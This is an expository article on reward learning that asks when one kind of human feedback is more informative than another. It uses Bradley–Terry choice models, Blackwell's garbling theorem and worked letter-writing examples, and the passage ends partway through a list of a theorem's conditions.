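# When One Kind of Human Feedback Is More Informative Than Another

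## Feedback as evidence about an unknown reward

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a machine infers what a person wants from that person's behaviour and judgments, usually because nobody has managed to write the goal down as a formula. The person may show the machine what to do, grade its attempts, choose between two of them, or explain what is wrong with one. Each kind of feedback provides some evidence but takes up the person's time, so the practical question is which kind to ask for when the hours of human attention are fixed.

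Human feedback costs much more than synthetic feedback. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one human preference label for a language model costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. An example that language models both write and judge costs one to two cents. Costs also differ between kinds of human feedback. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) notes that expert demonstrations are slow and costly to collect but show the desired behaviour directly, while comparisons may be easier to get but less direct. Written comments take labelers about three times as long as preferences, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). At that rate, a comment is worth collecting only if the machine learns more from it than from three preferences.

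Suppose a tenant wants a machine to write to the landlord about a leaking tap. In a demonstration, the tenant writes the letter as an example for the machine to learn from. In a scalar rating, the tenant grades a single draft, for example six out of ten. In a pairwise preference, or comparison, the tenant reads two drafts and picks the better one. In a critique, the tenant says in words, or by marking passages, what is right or wrong with a draft, such as "too apologetic, and it never asks for a date". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses "critique" differently, for any explicit judgment of a single result, often just good or bad, and classes remarks in words as natural language.

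### From an answer to a probability

All four answers are evidence about the same thing, a reward function. This is a rule that gives every possible result or course of behaviour a number, and the number is higher the better the result serves what the person wants. The machine never sees the rule. It starts with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before any feedback arrives, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

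P(reward | answer) = P(answer | reward) × P(reward) / P(answer)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the machine's belief after the answer. The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability that the person would give this answer if that reward function were true. The prior is the same for every kind of feedback, so the kinds can differ only in their likelihoods. An answer that is equally probable under every candidate reward function does not change the belief.

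Much practical training skips the full calculation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers fit one reward function to people's judgments, most often comparisons, and then train the system by trial and error to score well on it. Imitation learning trains the system to reproduce demonstrated behaviour without fitting a reward function, as in supervised fine-tuning of a language model on human-written answers. Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses demonstrations as evidence about the reward.

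### Feedback as a choice

Calculating the likelihood of feedback requires a model of how the person gives it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) provides the most general one, which treats every piece of feedback as a choice that approximately follows the reward. The model consists of a choice set and a grounding. The choice set contains the options the person picked from, whether or not anyone listed them explicitly. The grounding maps each option to behaviour that a reward function can score.

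When someone switches off a robot mid-task, their choice set is "off" and "do nothing". "Off" corresponds to the robot's path up to that moment followed by standing still, and "do nothing" corresponds to the path the robot was about to complete. The learner can therefore treat the switch-off as a comparison between the two paths and conclude that the first probably has the higher reward.

The probability of an option c, given a reward function r, is then proportional to exp(β × reward). In full:

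P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ(c) is the behaviour that option c grounds in, and the sum is over every option c′ in the choice set. If an option grounds in a range of behaviours, their average reward replaces r(ψ(c)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0, the person picks at random and the learner gains no information. As β goes to infinity, the person always picks the best option, so each answer rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better. Since β always appears multiplied by the reward, doubling all rewards and halving β changes no probability, and a value of β means little without a fixed reward scale. Researchers have often set β to 1, or to one value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek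 and colleagues (2022) argue for estimating it separately for each kind, because answering a comparison can be much easier than performing the task.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula from satisficing, the idea that people settle for good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount ε. Of the many patterns of choice with that shortfall, the exponential formula has the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further assumptions. A larger ε gives a smaller β. This derivation makes the formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way.

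For a comparison the choice set is the two results on show, x and y, and each grounds in itself:

P(x preferred to y) = exp(β r(x)) / [exp(β r(x)) + exp(β r(y))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (r(x) − r(y)))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and underlies most reward learning from preferences. The probability of choosing each result depends only on the gap between the two rewards. With β = 1, a person choosing between two results with equal rewards is equally likely to pick either. A gap of 1 gives the better result a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Mistakes are therefore common when the results are nearly equal and become rare as the gap grows.

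For a demonstration the choice set is everything the person could have done:

P(x | r) = exp(β r(x)) / Σ exp(β r(x′)), summed over all possible behaviours x′

Only the denominator has changed, but the difference is large. If the person chooses perfectly, a demonstration amounts to comparing the chosen behaviour with every alternative, so choosing one of a thousand possible letters amounts to 999 comparisons. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. A comparison between two paths that both reach the goal can show that the person dislikes the robot going on the rug, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the same good path also shows that reaching the goal matters, because the alternatives include paths that never get there.

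That extra evidence depends on the assumption that the tenant chose the letter from a thousand possible ones, though the tenant neither saw nor weighed them all. Jeon and colleagues concede that an implicit choice set is risky, since the learner may get the set wrong and infer a worse reward. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the formula is also not generally usable as it stands, because it sums over a very large and possibly infinite set of behaviours. A common solution is to break the demonstration into steps. At each step the person chooses among the available actions, valuing each by the reward it can be expected to lead to, and the likelihood of the demonstration is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Ghosal and colleagues use this version partly because a person cannot pick a whole course of events in advance when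 chance plays a role. Neither version addresses the problem, raised by Kaufmann and colleagues, that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine.

The common form lets the learner combine different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, the learner can multiply the likelihood of a demonstration by those of twenty comparisons and update a single belief about the reward.

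### What the choice model leaves out

Ratings fit badly into a model of feedback as a choice among options. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) write the choice set for a rating as one result paired with each possible grade. Every option then grounds in the same result, which has only one reward, so the exponential formula would make a grade of two as likely as a nine. To connect grades to rewards, they use a separate constraint that the reward equals the grade.

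Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, take the number less literally. They assume cutpoints along the reward scale, and the grade depends on where the person's noisy impression of the result falls among them. With three grades and cutpoints at −1 and 1, a result of reward 0 gets the middle grade 46% of the time, and a result of reward 2 gets the top grade 73% of the time. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the step from six to seven may reflect a larger difference in reward than the step from seven to eight. On the first reading a rating is cardinal, meaning that it shows how much better one result is than another. Baur and colleagues treat it as ordinal, so that it shows only which result is better. How much a learner can infer from a rating depends heavily on which reading is right.

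Jeon and colleagues handle the simplest rating, praise or punishment, in a third way. Citing evidence that people judge a robot against their expectations, they interpret praise as a preference for what the robot did over what the person expected, and punishment as the reverse. A thumbs-down is then a comparison in which the learner may never see the behavior the person preferred. Expectations also differ between people, which is consistent with the warning in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that scalar ratings are more expressive than comparisons but can be poorly calibrated.

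Critiques raise a different problem, although the choice model does cover some language. The choice set is everything the person might have said, and each remark grounds in all the behaviours consistent with it. For example, "Ask for a date" grounds in all letters that ask for a date. A robot that never moves would satisfy "Do not go into the water", but a learner that considers the alternative remarks can infer that the person did not want it to stay put, because someone who wanted that would have said so.

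To use the formula, someone still has to specify which behaviours each remark is consistent with, which Jeon and colleagues call a key difficulty. The formula as written also doesn't account for the draft that prompted the remark. A tenant who doesn't mention spelling may care a great deal about it but have received a draft with no spelling mistakes.

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, assume a "hypothesis verifier", which checks whether a candidate description of the task is consistent with the feedback on a given action. They use it instead of a model of how people produce their remarks, because such a model is difficult to make accurate in practice. In their example, a learner guesses the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If it guesses heads and hears "match", the verifier rules out 0 and keeps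 the other two. The theorist has to specify much less than with a full likelihood, but the verifier also extracts less information from the feedback. In this example, "match" is five times as probable under 0.5 as under 0.1, and a consistency check ignores that difference.

### A user who wants A or B

The contrast between kinds of feedback is easy to calculate in a small example. A user wants either a firm letter or a friendly one, and the learner starts out thinking the two equally likely. If the learner asks for a comparison, the user picks the wanted letter 80% of the time. In Bradley–Terry terms, β times the reward gap is then ln 4, about 1.39. If the learner asks for a critique, the user names the wanted letter half the time and never names the wrong one. The other half of the time, the user says nothing useful, which counts as silence.

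| Feedback | Answer | Probability if the user wants A | Probability if the user wants B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "A" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Comparison | "B" | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Critique | "A" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Critique | "B" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Critique | silence | 0.5 | 0.5 |

By Bayes' rule, a comparison that favours A raises the learner's belief in A from 50% to 80%, and a critique that names A raises it to 100%. Silence leaves it at 50%, but only because silence is equally likely whether the user wants A or B. If users who want B tended to keep quiet, silence would be evidence for B. The critique here is simplified, since real critics make mistakes.

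### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The table applies only when the user can give either kind of answer, and often they can't. A tenant who reads English well but writes it badly can choose between two drafts but cannot write a good letter for the learner to copy. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people also struggle to compare attempts with different starting conditions. A feedback type's breadth of applicability is the share of tasks, people and behaviours for which people can validly give it, which is separate from how much the learner gains from each answer. A demonstration might be as informative as fifty comparisons where someone can give one, yet be unavailable for most of the work.

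"More informative" has several formal meanings. The strictest is Blackwell's order, which *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) defines as ranking one source above another only if every decision maker prefers it. Another measure is how much an answer improves a particular decision on average. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot should request the kind of feedback with the greatest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Other researchers ask what would remain unknown after unlimited feedback of one kind, or how fast the error shrinks with each additional answer.

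These criteria can favour different kinds of feedback. In the room with the rug, one demonstration rules out more candidate reward functions than one comparison does. Yet *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations. Both results hold because the proof concerns the complete set of comparisons rather than a single one. That set can rank any two courses of behaviour, while demonstrations only compare a behaviour with alternatives from the same starting point. Neither result accounts for the time a person would need to give the feedback.

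## When one kind of feedback is better for every decision

A ranking in Blackwell's order holds for every decision, so whoever collects the feedback does not need to know what the learner will use it for. But many pairs of feedback types cannot be ranked this way.

### Garbling an answer

The order compares what Blackwell called experiments. In reward learning, an experiment lists the probability of each possible answer under each candidate reward function. The table for the user who wants a firm or a friendly letter contains two experiments, a comparison and a critique.

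To garble an experiment is to process its answers without any further knowledge of the reward. The processing can delete detail, merge several answers into one, or add noise by tossing a coin. Formally, B is a garbling of A if some table M, which gives the probability of reporting b after hearing a, satisfies

P_B(b | r) = Σ M(b | a) · P_A(a | r), summed over A's answers a, for every reward function r

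The same processing rule M has to work for every reward function, because a rule that changed with the reward would add information about the reward. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) emphasises that the definition requires a single rule for all parameter values.

Suppose a careful user picks the wanted letter 90% of the time. The learner takes each answer and flips it with probability 1/8. The processed answer is right if the original was right and stayed as it was, or was wrong and got flipped:

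0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.7875 + 0.0125 = 0.8

If the learner flips each answer from a 90%-accurate comparison with probability 1/8, the result is an 80%-accurate comparison, so the 80% comparison is a garbling of the 90% one. The reverse is impossible because the learner would have to flip answers with probability −1/6.

Likelihood ratios give a quicker test in some cases. One reward function serves as the reference, and an answer's ratios are its probabilities under each of the others divided by its probability under the reference. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) considers the case where A has as many possible answers as there are reward functions, and A's ratios, plotted as points, form the corners of a proper simplex (an interval, a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent). It proves that B is then a garbling of A exactly when all of B's ratios lie inside that simplex. With two reward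 functions, the simplex is an interval. The 90% comparison has ratios of 1/9 and 9, and the 80% comparison's ratios of 1/4 and 4 both lie between them, so the 80% comparison is a garbling of the 90% comparison.

### Blackwell's theorem

A decision consists of a prior over reward functions, a set of actions, and a payoff u for each action under each reward function. The learner hears an answer, updates its belief and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Its expected payoff with experiment A is

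V(A) = Σ max Σ P(r) · P_A(a | r) · u(action, r)

where the outer sum runs over answers, the maximum over actions and the inner sum over reward functions. For finitely many reward functions and answers, Blackwell's theorem says that B is a garbling of A if and only if V(A) ≥ V(B) for every prior, every action set and every payoff.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that a garbling is never better for any decision, but proved the converse only for two states of the world. Sherman and Stein proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, then gave a new proof that also covers experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

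One direction has a short proof. Suppose B is a garbling of A, and the learner has a good rule for acting on B's answers. A learner with A can garble each answer and apply the same rule to the result. Under every reward function, it then takes each action with the same probability as a learner with B, so it earns the same expected payoff. A learner with A can therefore always do at least as well, and may do better by using A's answers directly.

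Proving the converse takes some geometry. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents a short argument based on de Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018). Suppose B is not a garbling of A, and let the available actions be "report b", one for each of B's possible answers b. A learner with B can repeat the answer it receives, so the probabilities of its reports match B's table. A learner with A can produce only garblings of A, so it cannot reproduce B's table.

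Each table of report probabilities is a point in a space with one coordinate for every pair of report and reward function. The points that a learner with A can reach form a closed convex set, because the learner can reach any point between two others by choosing randomly between two ways of reporting. B's point lies outside this set, so by the separating hyperplane theorem some flat surface has the whole set on one side and B's point on the other. The equation of this surface has one coefficient for each pair of report and reward function. Using these coefficients as payoffs gives the decision the proof requires, because with an even prior the learner with B earns strictly more than any learner with A.

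Suppose A is the 80% comparison and B the 90% one. If the decision is which of the two letters to send, with a payoff of 1 for the right one, the expected payoff is 0.9 with B and 0.8 with A. When the Blackwell order does not rank A above B, we know only that B is better for some decision, and in larger problems that decision may be one that nobody would ever face.

Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, show that the condition "for every prior" can be checked using a single prior that gives every reward function nonzero probability, as long as all payoffs are allowed. This works because changing the prior on a reward function from p to q has the same effect on the learner's choices as multiplying the payoffs under that function by q/p. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* also fixes the action set, so that only the payoffs vary.

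The theorem also allows ties, where the higher-ranked feedback is no more useful for a particular decision. Two independent comparisons that are each 75% accurate rank above one, since the learner can ignore the second. But if the learner only has to pick the right letter from two that are equally likely at the start, the second comparison doesn't improve its accuracy, which stays at 75%. When the comparisons agree, the learner makes the same choice it would have made with one. When they disagree, each letter is again 50% likely, so the learner may as well follow the first.

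### More spread-out beliefs

The third form of the theorem concerns the learner's beliefs after the answer. The 80% comparison moves the learner's belief in the firm letter from 50% to either 80% or 20%, while the 90% comparison moves it from 50% to either 90% or 10%. Both pairs average 50%, but the second pair is further apart.

Now suppose the learner hears only the garbled answer, forms a belief of 80%, and then learns the original answer. With probability 7/8 the answer had not been flipped, and the belief rises to 90%. With probability 1/8 it had been flipped, and the belief drops to 10%. The average belief is still 80%. Each of B's posteriors splits in this way into several of A's posteriors with the same average, which statisticians call a mean-preserving spread. A ranks above B exactly when A's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of B's for every prior.

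QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows that A ranks above B if and only if A reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as B under every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy is one such measure. From an even prior, the 90% comparison reduces entropy by an expected 0.53 bits, and the 80% comparison by 0.28 bits. A larger expected reduction in entropy does not establish a ranking by itself, because the other kind of feedback may reduce a different measure more.

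### Pairs that can be ranked

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) describes the theorem's link to AI as "conceptual but precise". For kinds of feedback, the precise part is finding the garbling that turns one kind into the other. In several common cases, the garbling deletes part of the answer.

A critique can include a verdict, as in "the second draft is better, because the first never asks for a date". Deleting everything after the comma leaves the verdict, so the critique ranks above the verdict alone. The explanation may not help with a given decision, but a learner that can ignore it is no worse off for having it.

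A critique can also rank above a verdict that it does not contain. The critic in the earlier example names the wanted letter half the time and is otherwise silent. If the learner repeats any letter the critic names and tosses a coin when the critic is silent, it is right 50% + 25% = 75% of the time. The critique therefore ranks above any symmetric comparison that is up to 75% accurate, but not above the 80% comparison in the earlier table.

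A graded preference ranks above the binary preference computed from it. Suppose the user answers on a five-level scale, with these probabilities:

| Answer | If the user wants A | If the user wants B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefer A | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Slightly prefer A | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| About equal | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slightly prefer B | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Strongly prefer B | 0.02 | 0.40 |

The learner can merge the strong and slight preferences on each side and toss a coin for "about equal". If the user wants A, the merged answer is "A" with probability 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.80, the same as in the 80% comparison. Merging loses the difference between a strong preference, which raises the belief in A from 50% to 95%, and a slight one, which raises it to 79%. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also notes earlier work in which graded comparisons outperformed strict binary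 ones in practice.

A full ranking of four drafts is at least as informative as its top pick alone, since the learner can ignore the other three places. The Plackett–Luce model, a common extension of the exponential choice formula, assumes that the person chooses the best draft, then the best of the remaining three, and so on, with each choice following the exponential formula. Under this model, the top pick has the same distribution as a direct answer to "which of these four is best?". The order of any two drafts within the ranking also follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so the ranking is at least as informative as any single comparison between two of its drafts.

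Two recorded ratings are more informative than the preference computed from them. The learner computes that preference by picking the draft with the higher rating, or by tossing a coin if the ratings are equal. This discards the size of the gap between the ratings and whether both drafts were good or both bad.

### Stated preferences are separate answers

By the theorem, ratings are better than comparisons for every decision only if some processing of the ratings reproduces the probabilities of the choices people make when they see two drafts side by side. The last garbling doesn't show this, because it produces a preference from grades, while a person who compares the drafts directly is making a new judgment.

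Metz and colleagues say a common reason for using comparisons is the assumption that people find relative judgments easier than absolute scores. Suppose a user grades each of two letters "good" or "bad", and independently calls the wanted letter good 70% of the time and the other one good 30% of the time. The grades favor the wanted letter with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and they tie with probability 0.42. Breaking ties with a coin toss makes the preference computed from the grades 70% accurate.

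If the same user picks the right letter 90% of the time when seeing both together, no processing of the grades can match that. Even when one letter gets "good" and the other "bad", the learner's belief only reaches 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. The comparison is therefore more informative than the grades. The grades have likelihood ratios of about 5.4, 1 and 1/5.4, which all lie between the comparison's ratios of 1/9 and 9, so the pair of grades is a garbling of the comparison. This holds for two candidate reward functions. With more candidates, the grades could also show that the user dislikes both letters, which a comparison can't show.

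If the user could instead report the exact reward of each letter, and the learner knew β, the learner could reproduce a stated comparison by subtracting one reward from the other and tossing a coin with the Bradley–Terry probability. This works as long as the user follows the Bradley–Terry model. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes preferences as weaker feedback than outcome rewards, because they carry information only about the difference between two trajectories (complete courses of behaviour). Whether preferences are also weaker than human grades depends on how noisy the grades are.

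The same caution applies to graded preferences. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) found in a robot study that users considered a pairwise choice with an "about equal" option slightly but consistently easier than a finer scale. If people answer the easier question more carefully, their answers are not simply a coarser version of those they would give on the finer scale.

The distinction also affects whether a lower-ranked answer is worth collecting in addition to a higher-ranked one. A preference computed from recorded ratings adds nothing to them, but a second answer from the user can add information even if it is a lower-ranked kind of feedback. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* illustrates this with two noisy measurements. If their errors are independent, the noisier one still improves the estimate. The Blackwell order compares having A with having B, so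 it does not imply that B is redundant once the learner has A.

### From one answer to many

Blackwell proved that if question A ranks above question B, then a dataset of n independent answers to A ranks above a dataset of n independent answers to B. So if one available question ranks above all the others and costs the same, the learner should ask only that question. Blackwell adds that even choosing each question based on earlier answers can't do better.

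In Blackwell's example, a statistician knows how common each of two characteristics is in a population and wants to know whether they occur independently or overlap at one other specific rate. For each observation, the statistician can sample from people with the first characteristic, people without it, people with the second, or people without the second. Sampling from the rarest of these four groups ranks above the alternatives, so it is the best choice for every observation.

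The converse is false, because large samples can sometimes be ranked even when single answers can't. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) give examples in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*. So even if one comparison can't be ranked against one demonstration, it might still be possible to rank many comparisons against many demonstrations.

### Simulating a comparison with demonstrations

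For demonstrations and comparisons, the choice model gives an unexpectedly clean result about large numbers. Assume that a demonstration is a choice among whole trajectories, with probability p(x) proportional to exp(β r(x)). To simulate a comparison of x and y, the learner collects independent demonstrations and ignores them until one is either x or y. Write s = p(x) + p(y) for the pair's combined probability. The first match is x with probability

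p(x) + (1 − s) p(x) + (1 − s)² p(x) + … = p(x) / [p(x) + p(y)]

Both p(x) and p(y) have the same denominator, the sum over all possible trajectories, and it cancels:

p(x) / [p(x) + p(y)] = exp(β r(x)) / [exp(β r(x)) + exp(β r(y))]

This is the Bradley–Terry probability for a comparison with the same β. The learner can carry out the procedure without knowing the reward, so the procedure is a garbling. An unlimited supply of demonstrations therefore ranks above any comparison between two trajectories that the demonstrator could have chosen. If the person's β is twice as high for comparisons as for demonstrations, the learner can group its simulated comparisons in twos and keep the first group whose answers agree.

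The problem is that the learner needs an average of 1/s demonstrations to simulate one comparison, where s is the pair's combined probability. If s is 0.01, the average is 100. After 100 demonstrations there is still a 37% chance that none has matched, and it takes about 460 to reduce that chance to 1%. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the simulation is only approximate. Statisticians measure this kind of shortfall with Le Cam's deficiency.

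In realistic tasks, simulating a comparison can take impractically many demonstrations. There are about a trillion possible paths of 20 steps with four options at each step, so the learner would need about 550 billion demonstrations to simulate a comparison between a pair of average probability. Comparisons between two bad results are especially hard to simulate. If both are 10 units of reward below the best option and β is 1, the learner needs at least 11,000 demonstrations on average. A perfect demonstrator never produces either result, so the learner would wait forever.

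A single demonstration does not count as a comparison just because it matches x or y, even under the weaker order studied in *Weighted Garbling* (2024). That order allows some reweighting of A's answers before the garbling, but the weights must average one under every state of the world. Keeping only the demonstrations that match x or y breaks this condition, because the chance of a match depends on the reward. The number of demonstrations needed to get a match is itself evidence of how good the pair is relative to everything else, and the simulated comparison discards it.

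### Simulating a demonstration with comparisons

Comparisons can also simulate demonstrations if the learner chooses what to compare. The learner starts with any trajectory x, proposes an alternative y, and asks the person which is better. It then repeats the process from the trajectory the person chose. The proposals must be symmetric, meaning that the learner is as likely to propose y from x as x from y. Repeated proposals must also be able to reach every trajectory.

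In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths noticed that a common model of human choice has the same form as Barker's rule, a method for sampling from a probability distribution. Barker's rule accepts a move from x to y with probability p(y) / [p(x) + p(y)]. If p is proportional to exp(β r), this is again the Bradley–Terry formula.

The rule works because, once the chain's current trajectory is distributed like a demonstration, moves between any two trajectories are equally likely in both directions. Suppose three letters have demonstration probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the chain is at each letter with that probability, and the learner proposes each of the other two with probability 1/2. The chance that the chain is at the first letter and moves to the second is 0.6 × 1/2 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.1. The chance that it is at the second and moves to the first is 0.3 × 1/2 × 0.6/0.9,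 which is also 0.1. The same holds for every pair, so the probabilities stay the same. From any starting point the chain approaches this distribution, and after many comparisons its current letter is distributed almost exactly like a demonstration.

That result requires the same β for both kinds of feedback, but the two values can differ, as Ghosal and colleagues argue. Sanborn and Griffiths show that if people choose more or less sharply than the basic rule assumes, the chain settles on a power of the original distribution, which has the same ordering but a different spread. If the comparisons are made with β = 2, the chain therefore simulates demonstrations from someone with β = 2, even if the real demonstrator has β = 1.

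Sanborn and Griffiths also tried the method on people, using categories instead of rewards. They taught participants to recognise fish from a fish farm, whose heights followed a bell curve, and then repeatedly asked which of two fish came from the farm. Each participant's answers produced three chains of about 80 choices. They discarded the first 20 and used the rest to estimate the bell curve. They analysed 40 of the 50 recruits and excluded eight of the others because their chains had not converged, even though the fish differed only in height. For the 40 analysed, the estimated averages were close to the true ones, but the spreads tended to be too wide.

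Trajectories differ in many more ways than height. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Marjieh and colleagues, 2020) criticises the method because each binary choice yields little information and the chain explores slowly. Unlimited demonstrations and unlimited comparisons can simulate each other, but it takes many of either kind to simulate a few of the other.

### When chance decides the outcome

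Both simulations assume that the demonstrator chooses the whole trajectory, but a driver choosing between two roads doesn't control the traffic. In this example, the short road leads to a quick arrival 90% of the time and a traffic jam otherwise, while the long road always takes a moderate time. Among demonstrations that end in either a quick arrival or a jam, 90% end in a quick arrival whatever the driver prefers. Waiting for the first such demonstration therefore gives no information about which of the two outcomes the driver likes better, though a direct comparison would.

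The chain of comparisons fails too. Suppose β is 1 and the rewards are 3 for a quick arrival, 0 for the long road and −3 for a jam. A chain of comparisons between outcomes converges to 95% quick arrivals and 0.2% jams. Real demonstrations can't match these rates, because the driver can't choose to avoid the jam while taking the short road. The short road has an average reward of 2.4, so the driver takes it 92% of the time, and 9% of all demonstrations end in a jam.

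Comparing the options the driver controls fixes this problem. Both simulations then work again for the two roads under the average-reward rule of Jeon and colleagues, but the person has to judge a gamble instead of two finished trips.

If the learner uses the step-by-step model of demonstrations instead, the simulations can fail even without chance. Each step has its own denominator, which depends on the options available at that point, and these denominators may not cancel when two trajectories pass through different situations.

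## Kinds of feedback that cannot be ranked

Most kinds of feedback cannot be ranked against one another in Blackwell's order. For example, when the firm and friendly letters are equally likely at the start, the 80%-accurate comparison cannot be ranked against the critic who is silent half the time and otherwise always right.

Suppose the learner must send a letter and scores 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. A comparison is then worth 0.80 and a critique 0.75, so the comparison is better for this decision.

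Now suppose a wrong letter has a payoff of −10 and the learner may also send nothing, which has a payoff of 0. After a comparison, the learner is 80% sure, and sending the favoured letter has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. It sends nothing, so the comparison is worth 0. After a critique, the learner sends a letter only when the critic names one, and that letter is always right, so the critique is worth 0.5.

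Each kind of feedback is more useful than the other for one decision, so by Blackwell's theorem neither is a garbling of the other. In the version where the learner may send nothing, the comparison and the critique are equally useful when the loss from a wrong letter is 1.5. The comparison is better when the loss is smaller, and the critique is better when it is larger. Which one is better to buy can also depend on the learner's prior and the price of each answer.

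Rankings are rare because a rule that turns one yes/no answer into another has only two free numbers, the chance of reporting "yes" after a "yes" and the chance of reporting "yes" after a "no". These may be enough to match the required probabilities under two candidate reward functions, but each further reward function adds an equation that the same two numbers would satisfy only by coincidence. Even two comparisons usually cannot be ranked if they show different pairs of drafts, because each depends on a different gap in reward.

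### A test for all-or-nothing answers

The critique either settles the question or gives no information, and there is a simple test for whether such all-or-nothing feedback ranks above another kind. The test uses the other kind's overlap, which is the sum, over its possible answers, of each answer's lowest probability under any candidate reward function. Makur and Singh (2023) call this sum the Doeblin coefficient in *Doeblin Coefficients and Related Measures*. They cite the result that all-or-nothing feedback, which gives no information with probability e, ranks above another kind exactly when e is no larger than the other kind's overlap.

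The comparison's overlap is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The critic is silent with probability 0.5, which is larger than the overlap, so the critique does not rank above the comparison. Nair (2009), in *Capacity regions of two new classes of 2-receiver broadcast channels*, writes the same threshold as e ≤ 2p, where e is the probability that the critic is silent and p is the comparison's error rate.

The test works because a learner imitating a comparison must still report "A" or "B" when the critic is silent, and the probability of each report cannot then depend on which letter the user wants. These reports make up a share e of the total. The comparison's answers must therefore contain a share of that size that is the same under both reward functions. The overlap is the largest such share, so e cannot exceed it.

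A critic who was silent at most 40% of the time would rank above the comparison. The comparison cannot rank above the critic, even if the learner gets a thousand comparisons and only one critique. Any sequence of comparison answers could occur under either reward function, so the learner can never use them to guarantee a right answer.

### Two answers of each kind

Two independent critiques are both silent with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two comparisons have four possible results, whose lowest probabilities are 0.04, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, so their overlap is still 0.40. Since 0.25 is below 0.40, two critiques rank above two comparisons, although one critique does not rank above one comparison. The learner can simulate the pair of comparisons with this rule:

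| What the two critiques reveal | Report "both favour A" | Report "one each" | Report "both favour B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants A | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| The user wants B | 2% | 16% | 82% |

If the user wants A, the learner reports "both favour A" with probability 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.64, the same as for two real comparisons.

The result depends on the two silences being independent, but a user who cannot explain what is wrong with one draft may also be unable to explain what is wrong with the next. Two critiques rank above two independent comparisons only if the chance that both critiques are silent is at most 40%.

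Evidence the learner already has can also settle a ranking. Suppose the learner has one comparison and can add either a critique or a second comparison. With two reward functions, one set of feedback ranks above another if, for every way of acting on the second set, some way of acting on the first makes neither kind of mistake more often. A learner with two comparisons that sends A only when both favour it does so 64% of the time when A is wanted and 4% of the time when it isn't. With a critique in place of the second comparison, the learner can raise the first rate to 66% without raising the second. If the learner instead sends A unless both comparisons favour B, the rates are 96% and 36%, and with the critique it can raise the first to 96.5% without raising the second. No other cases need checking, so the critique is the better addition for every decision.

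### Large samples and Rényi divergences

Mu and colleagues found a general condition for when many answers of one kind rank above equally many of another. It uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how different the answers look under two reward functions. If r is the true reward function and r′ the other one, the divergence for a number t > 0 other than 1 is

R(t) = 1/(t − 1) · log Σ P(a | r)^t · P(a | r′)^(1 − t), summed over answers a

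At t = 1 the formula is replaced by its limit, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. Larger values of t put more weight on answers that strongly favour r. The divergence of n independent answers is n times that of one, so which kind has the higher divergence does not depend on n.

The theorem says that A ranks above B for all large enough equal samples if and only if A has the higher divergence for every t and with either reward function as the truth. It has several conditions:

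- There are exactly two candidate reward functions, and the answers are independent.
- Both kinds of feedback are "bounded", meaning that there is a limit to how strongly an answer can favour either reward function.
- The pair is "generic", meaning that the strongest possible evidence for each reward function differs between the two kinds.

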